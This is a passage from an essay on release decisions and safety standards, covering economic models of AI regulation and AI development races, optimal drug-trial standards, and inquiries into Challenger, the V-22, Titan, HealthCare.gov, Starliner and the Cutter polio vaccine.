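Approval standards also affect who applies. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) considers drug companies that know more about their products than the regulator does, and puts the cost of the final stage of trials at $50 million. If an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing, a company that knows its drug is ineffective will pay for the trial only if approval is worth more than $2 billion. Expensive trials therefore deter some bad applications, and in one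 of the cases the paper examines, this justifies a looser standard. A test that costs almost nothing to rerun has no such deterrent effect, so its developer should face a stricter standard or a limit on the number of attempts.

### When the developer sincerely believes the product is safe

A firm may also test too little because it is too optimistic. If a firm would pay for all the harm in the worked example but thinks the chance of a flaw is 1% instead of 5%, it calculates expected costs of 1, 1.5 and 2.25, the same as the firm that bears a fifth of the harm. An outsider could not tell the two firms apart from the release date.

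Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) built a model around this kind of optimism in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. One developer sells an AI system over two periods. In the first, it can release the system to everyone or run a beta test, releasing it to a limited number of users. A larger beta test is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is, and the developer can withdraw the system in the second period.

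Let u be the gain to a user after subtracting any harm to that user, and let σ² be the harm that each extra user is expected to do to every household. There are N households. The developer's own exposure to the harm, χ, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (the same as a household's). The developer releases the system to everyone at once if

u ≥ χσ²

while a regulator who counts all the harm would allow this only if

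u ≥ (N + χ)σ²

The developer also believes in a lower σ² than the regulator does, which widens the gap.

If the developer and the regulator agreed about the risk, making the developer pay for any damage afterwards would solve the problem. This fails when the developer is optimistic, because a developer who expects no damage doesn't expect to pay anything. The regulator could instead charge a tax in advance, adjusted for the developer's beliefs, but it would have to ask developers what they believe, and they would all claim to be pessimists because optimists would pay more.

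Guerreiro and colleagues propose a rule that the regulator can apply without knowing what the developer believes. If the risk is uncertain enough, the regulator caps the number of first-period users, then uses the results to decide whether to approve or withdraw the system. Withdrawal can be right even when the test suggests little harm, if too much uncertainty remains. They cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of a voluntary test of this kind.

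Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs, so in their model a developer who disagrees is wrong by assumption. They also leave out the fixed costs of running a test. If nobody can reverse the first release, beta testing serves no purpose, and the best rule is to allow only systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms.

The recommendation has also changed with the model. In the 2023 version, Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro found that regulatory approval alone was not enough, and recommended combining mandatory beta testing with liability for harm. Both versions support compulsory testing, but there is no settled theoretical answer on what should accompany it.

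### Releasing slowly while learning about harm

A dangerous technology can also spread one industry at a time. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) asked how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that increases growth but may cause a disaster, when nobody knows at the start whether it will. In their model, if a disaster happens, some industries cannot return to the old technology, and a more powerful new technology does more damage.

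An industry should switch when its immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. That loss is the chance that a disaster arrives in the coming year, times the chance that the industry cannot switch back, times the long-run loss from being stuck. Each year without a disaster slightly lowers the estimated chance of one in the next year, so more industries can safely switch over time.

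In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous and, if it is, an average wait of 20 years before the disaster. By Bayes' theorem, 20 years without a disaster reduces the 20% to about 8%, and 40 years reduces it to about 3%. They also assume that half of the industries using the technology when disaster strikes cannot switch back, and that the damage in each is between one and five times its output. Under these assumptions, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%.

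At 3.8% growth, it takes almost 60 years. Faster growth delays adoption only when the damage from a disaster is large compared with output. This is because growth increases that damage, and because a short delay gives up relatively little of the benefits' total value when most of them lie in the future. When the damage is small compared with output, faster growth speeds up adoption.

Private firms adopt the technology too early in this model, because they count only the part of the damage that falls on them. Industries may also adopt it in the wrong order, since adoption can be profitable for an industry's owners and dangerous to the public. Taxing every industry at the same rate cannot correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a regulator can do better than an unregulated market by temporarily barring adoption in the industries where it could do the most damage.

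Acemoglu and Lensman's case for waiting assumes that society learns about the danger at the same rate no matter how few industries use the technology. They accept that early use might teach society something and leave the question to future work. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that if people discover the harms mainly through use, it is generally better to adopt sooner, especially if adoption is reversible. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* concludes that, unless people are very worried, a pause is justified by what they can learn during it.

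### Races that reward cutting safety work

In the worked example, the rival's only role was to take 3 a month from the firm. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models rivals who respond to one another. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so safety work always slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

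A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, each of the other teams gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams, with abilities spread evenly between 0 and μ, and none of them knows how able it or anyone else is. A team that cuts its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens one time in n, so the expected loss is ε/n. The two balance when

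s = μ / (en)

or at full safety, if the formula gives more than 1.

With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, s is 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the risk to zero. A higher μ also lowers the risk, because differences in ability then decide the race and a team gains little by cutting safety.

Information about ability increases the risk. With two teams and full enmity, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, whether each team knows only its own ability or both teams' abilities. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and a leading team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners.

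These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues assume that one team takes the whole prize, that safety work never helps a team to win, and that every team feels the same enmity. If customers or regulators refuse unsafe products, safety work also helps a team to win. But the model still explains why a team may cut its safety work even though it too would suffer from a disaster. Each team would accept a slower race if the others did too, so rivals can achieve by agreement what a well-meaning firm cannot achieve alone.

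### The cost of delay and the right standard of proof

A longer trial can kill people too. If a drug has a 40% chance of working and would save 1,000 lives a year if it did, a six-month delay causes an expected 200 deaths. These victims are harder to identify than those of a bad drug. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an article from a free-market advocacy group, describes them as buried in an "invisible graveyard" and argues that the FDA, the US drug regulator, is too slow because newspapers write about people killed by a bad drug but seldom about those who died waiting for a good one. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, also blames the agency's caution on its fear of criticism. This incentive is plausible, and is the same as the official's in the table above, but it does not show whether the agency is too cautious, or by how much.

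In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) tried to calculate how strict drug trials should be. A conventional trial allows an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing, whatever the disease. With a stricter limit, fewer ineffective drugs are approved but more effective ones are rejected, unless the trial is also made larger. The right limit therefore depends on how bad each mistake would be.

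An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) explains the method. They considered a trial that gives half the patients the drug and the other half a placebo or the existing treatment, and assumed the drug either works or has side effects and no benefit. They put a number on the harm from each wrong decision, using US data on the burden of different diseases, and also counted the harm to patients who receive an ineffective treatment during the trial. They then looked for the combination of trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm.

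For pancreatic cancer, which had almost no effective treatment, the best limit was 27.9%, more than ten times the conventional one. It was 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was 1.2%, below the conventional limit. The FDA was thus too cautious about some diseases and not cautious enough about others. The 2019 version gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

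Montazerhodjat and Lo also argue that a drug for 100,000 patients needs a larger trial than a drug for 10,000, because the result will affect more people. By that reasoning, a device intended for hundreds of millions of users justifies an unusually large trial.

The conventional limit is sometimes close to the best one. *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* takes account of patients' own preferences about risk. For a hypothetical trial with 600 patients in each group, the best limit was 3.2%.

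All such calculations depend on the values someone assigns to the possible outcomes. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) quotes a warning from 1994 that the consequences of stopping a trial are so uncertain that any values attached to them are "rather speculative". A company that chooses its own values could justify almost any release date, so it matters who sets them and whether they do so before seeing the results. Regulators have been slow to let the standard vary with such values. The FDA issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods in drug trials in January 2026, but according to *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026), the first approach it proposes for designing a trial is still to control the rate at which ineffective drugs pass.

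The severity of a disease is a better reason to accept doubt about whether a drug works than doubt about its side effects. Montazerhodjat and Lo assign a value to the harm from side effects in advance, which they can do only for harms that somebody has thought of. A dying patient may reasonably accept an unknown risk for a chance of recovery, but a healthy person offered a vaccine, or a bystander near a self-driving car, has much less to gain from accepting one.

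## Accident and failure inquiries: Challenger, the V-22, the Titan submersible and HealthCare.gov

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Key officials in the launch chain had not known that the engineers responsible for its boosters opposed the launch, whereas decision models usually assume that the person who signs has seen the evidence. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the decision from testimony and internal documents in *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* (1986).

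### How Challenger's joints became an accepted risk

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, with the second as a backup. The designers did not expect hot gas to reach either ring. But in a 1977 test the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed, and hot gas partly burned a ring on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981.

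In *An Accident Rooted in History*, its chapter on the years before the accident, the commission found that NASA and Thiokol had responded to ring damage by increasing the amount they considered acceptable. Thiokol calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. Reviewers accepted this margin of about 5% as a reason to keep flying. On a flight in April 1985, the first ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. The second ring held, but it had also begun to burn.

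Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, responded with a launch constraint, which barred further flights until somebody solved the problem or gave sufficient reason to think it would not occur on the next flight. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. Mulloy testified that the constraint obliged him to address the problem at each flight readiness review, but the commission found no mention of the constraint or the waivers in any briefing document from those reviews. NASA's rules also required his office to report the constraint to the managers of the shuttle programme, but it did not.

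The constraint covered only the nozzle joints. The joint that failed on Challenger was a field joint, which connected two booster segments and had a similar seal. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, pointed out to Mulloy that if the damage analysis was wrong for one kind of joint, it was suspect for the other.

In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem, although nobody had fixed it. Brian Russell, the engineer who drafted the request, explained, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's tracking staff marked the problem closed on 23 January, five days before the launch. Mulloy called the closure an error. It kept the launch constraint off the list of open problems at Challenger's review.

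By then some engineers also suspected that cold made the seals less effective. In January 1985 a shuttle had flown with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch so far, and hot gas had blown past the first ring and blackened the grease behind it. In a booster, the ring had to seal within a fraction of a second. Thiokol then tested how quickly a squeezed ring sprang back when the metal moved away from it. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes.

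The Online Ethics Center's *Supporting Materials* reproduce two warnings from that summer. On 31 July Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, wrote that if a field joint suffered the same damage, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held. Three weeks later his colleague Arnold Thompson recommended thicker shims and a wider ring to reduce the risk while flights continued. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, thought the company should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals. When the commission asked whether he had said so, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

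### The night before the launch

On 27 January forecasters expected 22°F overnight and about 26°F at the planned launch time. At about 2:30 p.m. Florida time, Ebeling called Thiokol's engineers together in Utah. He later recalled their concern that the forecast was far below the temperatures for which they had flight data or had qualified the booster. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, asked the engineers to prepare a recommendation. He wanted engineering rather than programme management to make the decision.

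At 5:45 p.m. Thiokol told Marshall that the launch should wait. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, took this as a recommendation to delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions. Lovingood suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, but Reinartz decided against it.

A second call began at 8:45 p.m. Boisjoly explained that a cold ring would be harder and would seal more slowly. Someone asked him to quantify his concern, and he said he could not, although he had been trying to get more data since October. Someone else objected that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that much more soot had got past on the 53°F flight. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, then recommended against launching below 53°F, and Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster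 programme, supported him.

George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy thought the data did not support a limit of 53°F. He objected to setting a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the existing rules, and said it might ground the shuttle until April.

At about 10:30 p.m. Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, but the break lasted thirty. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, told the room that management had to make a decision. Thompson sketched the joint again and Boisjoly showed photographs of the soot, but both stopped when they saw that they were not getting through. Boisjoly recalled no engineer speaking in favour of launching. Mason asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the four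 managers made the decision among themselves.

Their two main reasons were that a ring could lose three times as much material as on the worst earlier flight and still seal, and that the second ring would hold if the first failed. But NASA had reclassified the joint in December 1982 as one with no dependable backup.

Kilminster read out the new recommendation at about 11 p.m. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Kilminster then signed and faxed the recommendation. McDonald, who was with the NASA managers in Florida, kept arguing for a delay. He said he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a launch outside the temperatures for which the motor was qualified.

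### Who had to prove what

Boisjoly and Lund both testified that the usual burden of proof had been reversed. Contractors normally had to show that they were ready to fly. Lund said of that evening, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He did not recognise the change until several days later.

Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason said NASA's remarks made little difference to him. The Presidential Commission still concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

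The engineers could not have met this burden of proof even with perfect knowledge of the joints. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, observed that five of the six field joints did not fail, so a proof that all of them would fail would have been wrong. Suppose each joint had a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others. Nobody could have proved that any particular joint would fail, yet the chance of at least one failing, and so of losing the shuttle, would have been 47%.

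The available data supported the engineers more strongly than anyone realised that night. The managers compared only the flights with damaged seals, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. The commission added the undamaged flights. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage in the field joints, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the dividing line was chosen from the same data, but the pattern was still a strong reason not to launch at 31°F.

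The record of successful flights did not prove much either. By the method behind the rule of three, 24 flights without a loss cannot rule out a loss rate of about 12%. None of those flights had launched below 53°F. Mulloy could cite ground firings of the motor at temperatures down to 40°F, but the motors lay on their sides in those tests, and workers had smoothed the protective putty in the joints beforehand, which they did not do for flights.

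NASA reversed the burden of proof again the next morning. Ice had formed on the launch tower, and Rockwell, which built the orbiter (the part that carries the crew), said it could not assure NASA that the launch was safe. NASA managers noted that Rockwell had not asked them to stop, and went ahead. Ice did not cause the accident, and the commission thought Rockwell's advice had been ambiguous. But it criticised NASA for apparently requiring a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe.

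### Who was never told

At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich and told him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters, but did not mention the dispute about the seals. Mulloy believed that the dispute was for his own level to settle and that Thiokol's new recommendation had settled it. At 5 a.m. the two men told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that Thiokol had raised a concern and then withdrawn it. Lucas did not tell Aldrich either, because Lucas was outside that reporting line.

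Aldrich testified that he had not known of Thiokol's objections, as did the launch director, the head of the Kennedy Space Center and the NASA official in charge of space flight. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known. Lucas and Hardy gave similar testimony about the extent of the engineers' opposition, although such claims are easy to make after an accident.

Between 7 and 9 a.m., the ice crew measured about 8°F near the bottom of the right booster, close to the joint that failed, but did not report it because no launch rule covered surface temperatures. The commission added in *The Silent Safety Program* that nobody had invited safety staff to the teleconference. Marshall's safety office reported to the director who oversaw hardware development, and it had lost staff as the number of flights rose.

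The House Committee on Science and Technology, in *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), blamed years of poor technical decisions by senior people who knew about the O-ring flaws and kept flying while they worked through a 27-month plan to correct them. It disagreed that poor communication was the underlying problem. Thiokol and Marshall had briefed NASA headquarters on the O-rings in August 1985, and the committee found that information about the flaws had reached every level of management. It traced the pressure to NASA's goal of 24 flights a year and accepted that Congress had helped to create that pressure.

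The two diagnoses call for different remedies. If the commission was right, a rule requiring every serious objection to reach top managers might have saved the crew. But by the committee's account, those managers had already seen a detailed version of the warning and misjudged it. There is evidence for both views, since the August briefing covered the damage to the rings, but the engineers' objection to launching in such cold never went above Marshall's managers.

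### The V-22: a test plan cut to a third

Nobody flew the tests that would have supplied the missing evidence on the V-22 Osprey. The Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. In April 2000, two Ospreys slowed and descended too fast while approaching Marana, Arizona. One rolled over and crashed, killing the 19 Marines on board, according to The Seattle Times' *After deadly Osprey crashes, Marines' dream machine may face its own demise* (2001). A rotor that sinks too quickly through its own downwash loses lift, a condition called vortex ring state. If this happens to only one of the Osprey's two rotors, the aircraft rolls.

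The V-22 test programme was supposed to explore fast descents. According to *Defense Acquisitions* (2001), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the developers planned to test 103 conditions, cut the plan to 49 to save time and money, and flew 33. GAO also found that the programme had deleted, postponed or simulated other development tests.

The Marine Corps had a reasonable reply. The aviation journalist Paul Lewis reported that investigators blamed pilot error, because the crew had descended far faster than the 800 feet per minute the flight manual allowed at low speed. The Osprey had also completed 2,800 hours of test flights. But hours spent in other kinds of flight are weak evidence about fast descents, and pilots cannot learn from a limit in a manual what will happen if they exceed it. More tests might have led to better training or a cockpit warning, though nobody can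 show that they would have prevented the crash.

The next decision was whether to begin full-rate production in December 2000. In August the Department of Defense's inspector general found 22 deficiencies that the programme would not correct and test in time. According to FlightGlobal, the Marine Corps replied that the aircraft had missed only 17 of 243 requirements, none of those 17 "major", and asked for waivers. GAO briefed defence officials on the risks in November. In December a second Osprey crashed, bringing the year's deaths to 23, a figure given at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing. That crash began with a hydraulic leak that a software fault made worse, so the missing descent tests would not have prevented it.

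This time, by GAO's own account, its findings led the department to postpone full-rate production. In December 2001 a senior official authorised test flights to resume around the following April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *V-22 Osprey Tilt-Rotor Aircraft* (2002). The aircraft's safety is still in question. Moldafsky (2026), in *Osprey Aircraft*, told Congress that more oversight and better information sharing would improve it.

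### Titan: when the objector loses his job

OceanGate, a US company, took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic in Titan, a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. Titan imploded on 18 June 2023, killing OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush, who was piloting it, and four others.

David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, inspected the Titan in January 2018, before its first deep dives. He objected that nobody had scanned the hull for hidden flaws. He pointed out that the viewport's manufacturer would certify it only to 1,300 metres, while the Titanic lies at about 3,800 metres. OceanGate planned to rely on sensors that would detect the sound of breaking fibres, but Lochridge warned that they might give only milliseconds of notice.

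OceanGate dismissed Lochridge and later sued him, arguing that he was not an engineer and that it had not hired him to do engineering work. He complained to the federal workplace-safety agency, which informed the Coast Guard, but neither agency stopped the dives.

A later objection did stop OceanGate for a time. Tony Nissen, the company's engineering director, testified that he refused to let Titan go to the Titanic in 2019, after the hull had cracked, and that Rush then fired him. OceanGate replaced the hull, and Titan reached the wreck several times in 2021 and 2022.

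In July 2022 the people on board Titan heard a loud bang as it came up from a dive, and the strain readings from the hull changed afterwards. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, concluded in 2025 that layers of the carbon fibre had separated. OceanGate misread its data and did not realise it should take the vessel out of service. The board also found that the company's engineering process had never established how strong or durable the hull was.

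The Coast Guard's 2025 report called the Titan deaths preventable. It blamed inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection, and a workplace where the threat of dismissal discouraged staff from raising concerns. It also criticised the slow official response to Lochridge's complaint.

Titan's successful dives were particularly misleading evidence of its safety, because a deep dive can damage a carbon-fibre hull. A long record of safe dives might therefore mean the hull was closer to failure. Rush's presence on board suggests he believed the vessel was safe. Making him bear more of the harm would probably not have changed his mind, because he was already risking his life.

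### HealthCare.gov: a signature from higher up

HealthCare.gov, the US government's website for buying health insurance under the Affordable Care Act, had to open on 1 October 2013. Before a federal agency puts such a system into service, an official must sign an authorisation accepting the remaining security risk. Developers were still writing parts of the site in September, so the security testers could not examine the whole system.

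Teresa Fryer, the chief information security officer of the agency responsible, later told congressional investigators that she had recommended refusing the authorisation. The agency's chief information officer, Tony Trenkle, would normally have signed it, but he did not. On 27 September, two other officials warned Marilyn Tavenner, the head of the agency, in a memorandum that the untested parts of the system created uncertainty that could count as a high risk. They proposed a six-month authorisation with extra monitoring and a full security test within 60 to 90 days of the opening. Tavenner signed the authorisation. On a separate page, three senior technical officials acknowledged that these measures would not reduce the risk to the system itself on opening day.

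HealthCare.gov failed almost at once, but for other reasons. It could not handle the number of visitors, and internal notes recorded six enrolments on the first day. The contractors told Congress that testing of the complete system had begun only about two weeks before the launch, and that they would have preferred months.

The site passed a full security test in December, and Fryer told Congress the following month that she would now recommend authorisation. In 2016 GAO counted 316 security incidents involving the site over about 17 months. Some had exposed personal information, but GAO found no evidence that an outside attacker had stolen sensitive data. Tavenner had accepted a real uncertainty for a limited time, and the feared attack apparently never came, but that does not show that the risk was acceptable. Few people would have heard about her signature if the website had not crashed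 for unrelated reasons.

### Starliner: a decision in each direction

Boeing's Starliner capsule first carried astronauts in June 2024. NASA launched it with a known helium leak, and several thrusters failed as it approached the International Space Station. Thrusters had also failed on earlier uncrewed flights. In February 2026 NASA published an investigation that classified the flight as its most serious type of mishap. The investigators blamed faulty hardware, gaps in qualification testing and poor leadership, so their findings also concern the decision to launch.

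NASA required proof that Starliner was safe, rather than proof that it was unsafe, before it would let the two astronauts return in it. Boeing believed the capsule could bring them home safely, but NASA's managers could not predict well enough how the thrusters would behave, and in August they decided to bring it back empty. It landed safely in September, though a single safe landing does not prove that Boeing was right. The astronauts stayed on the station until March 2025, when a SpaceX capsule brought them home.

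### Three explanations of how organisations get there

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is the best-known attempt to explain such decisions. In her account, NASA's engineers and managers analysed each new sign of damage by the accepted procedures and judged it tolerable, and each judgement became the baseline for the next. Choices that looked reckless to outsiders had come to seem ordinary to the people making them. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, and she rejected the view that managers had knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule.

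*Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks* (1988), by William Starbuck and Frances Milliken, places more emphasis on the effects of success. Engineers build in safety margins, and managers look for savings. Each success makes the remaining margin look wasteful, so the organisation trims it a little further, and it learns that it has trimmed too much only when something fails.

Jens Rasmussen proposed a more general model in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). An organisation works within three limits, beyond which it goes bankrupt, overworks its staff or has an accident. Managers push it away from bankruptcy and workers push it away from overwork, so it drifts towards an accident. Everyone may be acting sensibly given their own position. The accident limit is also the hardest to see, because people feel the pressures of money and workload every day.

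All three explanations fit Challenger's early history. The rising limit on acceptable damage is Vaughan's main example of normalization. NASA also cut safety staff after declaring the shuttle operational, as Starbuck and Milliken would expect. The teleconference is harder to explain by normalization, since Boisjoly and Thompson plainly did not regard a launch in such cold as normal. Vaughan answers that everyone that night still followed the usual rules of a readiness review, which favoured numerical data over judgement, and the engineers had little of it.

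The V-22's managers cut tests to save time and money, which fits only Rasmussen's model. They had not grown used to accidents in fast descents, and no run of success had persuaded them that the tests were unnecessary. HealthCare.gov had never opened, so it had no history of success or tolerated faults. Its development ran late against a fixed opening date and used up the time for testing. Rasmussen's model covers that pressure, though "drift" poorly describes something that happened in a few weeks.

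The first two theories partly fit Titan. OceanGate kept diving after the bang of 2022, and earlier visits to the Titanic may have made the vessel seem proven. But Lochridge objected before Titan had any record of success, and the company fired him rather than gradually persuading him that the hull was normal. None of the three theories explains much about a leader who removes the people who disagree.

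Rasmussen's model fits the most cases, but partly because it rules out so little. Almost every project is short of money and time, and most do not end in disaster. To predict an accident with the model, someone would have to measure beforehand how close an organisation was to the limit of safe operation. Vaughan's theory and Starbuck and Milliken's are more specific, but both were developed from the Challenger case, so their success in explaining it is not an independent test. Experiments on near misses, covered in a later section, test part of the argument more directly.

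### The forms an override takes

Leaders in these cases had several ways to proceed without telling the engineers that they were wrong, and some of those ways left no record of an override.

One way to press for approval is to shift the burden of proof onto those who doubt the device is safe, which works especially well after a short trial. Thiokol's engineers had spent months asking for more tests on the O-rings, and their opponents then treated the missing results as a weakness in the engineers' case.

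Waiving a limit is more visible, and it can be legitimate if someone examines the reasons each time. Challenger's launch constraint gave little protection because the same man imposed and waived it. OceanGate had no comparable limit to waive, since it never had Titan certified by an independent body that inspects ships and submersibles.

Managers often cut a test plan before anyone has identified a specific danger. The V-22's managers removed the tests that might have produced a warning about fast descents, so they had no such warning to overrule. Postponing a test until after release, as happened with HealthCare.gov, has the same effect on the first users as removing it.

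Changing who signs is another way to get round an objection, though it is not always improper. The US military standard for system safety deliberately sends graver risks to more senior officials, and by that logic Tavenner was a suitable person to accept a high risk. The change becomes an evasion when the new signatory knows less than the old one and does not hear why the old one refused. At Thiokol, Lund stayed in his post, but after he recommended as an engineer not to launch, Mason asked him for another recommendation as a manager.

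The last form is to keep the warning from the person who could act on it. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Mulloy thought the dispute over the O-rings was settled, and the Presidential Commission found that a 1983 rule change had already removed the general duty to report booster safety problems to the shuttle programme's managers. Sending everything upwards can cause problems too. The House Committee on Science and Technology complained that NASA circulated so much information that its recipients could not pick out what mattered. NASA has since given dissenters a formal route to the top, which the section on independent sign-off examines.

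### The warnings that inquiries never count

Because an inquiry starts with a failure and works backwards, it can establish that staff gave a warning, but not how often leaders overrule similar warnings without a failure following.

Suppose that organisations sign off 1,000 devices, staff object to 200 of them, and leaders release them all. Four devices cause disasters, three of which followed an objection. Investigators of those four will find an overruled warning in 75% of cases. This doesn't prove that leaders should always listen, since 197 of the 200 overruled warnings led to no disaster. The objections were still informative, because devices that drew one were 12 times as likely to cause a disaster (1.5% against 0.125%). Nobody could calculate either rate from the four inquiries alone, because both depend on the 996 releases that nobody investigated.

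Whether leaders should have listened also depends on the cost of waiting. If a disaster costs 1,000 and a delay that would prevent it costs 5, delaying all 200 devices is worthwhile, because it costs 1,000 in total and prevents three disasters that would cost 3,000. If each delay costs 50, delaying them all costs 10,000, which is more than the disasters would cost.

Hindsight also distorts the evidence in an inquiry. Investigators know which component failed, so they search the files for warnings about that component and pay less attention to other warnings that competed with them at the time. Witnesses also know the outcome, and they have reputations to protect. Lovingood and Reinartz took part in the same call at 5:45 p.m. and gave different accounts of whether Thiokol had recommended a delay.

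Even Challenger's history includes overrides that did no visible harm. Mulloy waived the launch constraint for six flights before Challenger's last, and all six crews returned safely. If the weather had been warmer on 28 January, the seventh crew might have returned too, and no commission would have been set up to discover the waivers.

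## Case histories from vaccines and medicines, where some warnings prevailed

Medical regulators have to answer every application they receive, so their files record refusals as well as disasters. Two American vaccine programmes, in 1955 and 1976, went ahead despite warnings. In 1960 and 2020, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made companies wait for more evidence.

### The Cutter incident: a large trial of other companies' vaccine

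Jonas Salk's polio vaccine contained poliovirus killed with formaldehyde. In 1954 the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the charity that had paid for its development, organised a field trial with about 1.8 million schoolchildren, some 440,000 of whom received the vaccine.

The safety checks before that trial were strict. According to the US Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955), the maker's laboratory, Salk's and the government's Laboratory of Biologics Control all had to test the vaccine. By March 1954 two of the first six batches had failed the government's tests and another two had failed the makers'. The Foundation's advisers postponed the trial for four weeks. They let it proceed after newer batches had passed the tests and Salk had injected about 7,500 children around Pittsburgh with factory-made vaccine, without apparent harm.

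On 12 April 1955 Thomas Francis, who had evaluated the trial, announced that the polio vaccine was safe and effective. The same day, a group of consultants unanimously recommended licensing it, and the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare licensed six makers. By the next day the government laboratory had released thirteen lots, four of them from Cutter Laboratories in California. The laboratory no longer required three sets of tests and released most lots based on the makers' records. It had completed its own tissue-culture tests on about half of the lots and monkey tests on six.

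The 1954 field trial did not include Cutter's vaccine. Cutter had produced lots that passed the tests, but the Foundation used vaccine only from the two largest producers, to reduce variation. By late May 1955, 59 of the roughly 409,000 people injected with Cutter's vaccine had developed paralytic polio, about 1 in 7,000. A fault that common would have caused about 60 cases in a trial the size of the 1954 one, so the trial was large enough to have revealed the fault if it had used Cutter's vaccine.

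Bernice Eddy, a scientist at the government laboratory, may already have had direct evidence against Cutter. According to Infinite Women's *Bernice Eddy*, an online biography, she found in August 1954 that three of six Cutter samples had paralysed monkeys. She told her supervisor, William Workman, who never informed the licensing committee. Workman ran the laboratory and met the consultants on the day they recommended the licences, so if this account is right, he could have told them about her findings in person.

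Most of the support for Eddy's story is retrospective. A National Library of Medicine summary of a 1986 interview with Albert Sabin, who developed a rival polio vaccine, mentions that she reported live virus in monkeys given Cutter's vaccine. The Public Health Service's 1955 chronology lists only negative results for the six production lots that the laboratory had fully tested before licensing. Both accounts can be true if Eddy's samples came from other lots.

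### Why the safety tests missed live virus

Salk believed that formaldehyde killed the virus at a steady rate, so that the logarithm of the surviving amount, plotted against time, would form a straight line. If each dose started with a million live particles and each day of treatment killed 90% of those remaining, there would be one live particle per dose after six days and one per million doses after twelve. Testers could measure only the early part of this decline, and Salk relied on the line to predict the rest.

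In 1958, Time reported testimony from a lawsuit against Cutter in which Wendell Stanley, a Nobel prizewinner, said he had often seen the killing of the virus depart from Salk's prediction, including in large vaccine factories. The Public Health Service had similarly concluded in 1955 that manufacturers quite often found live virus after the treatment should have destroyed all of it. Salk's extrapolation had the same weakness as the software projections that Butler and Finelli criticised, because it fitted the measurable range but failed beyond it.

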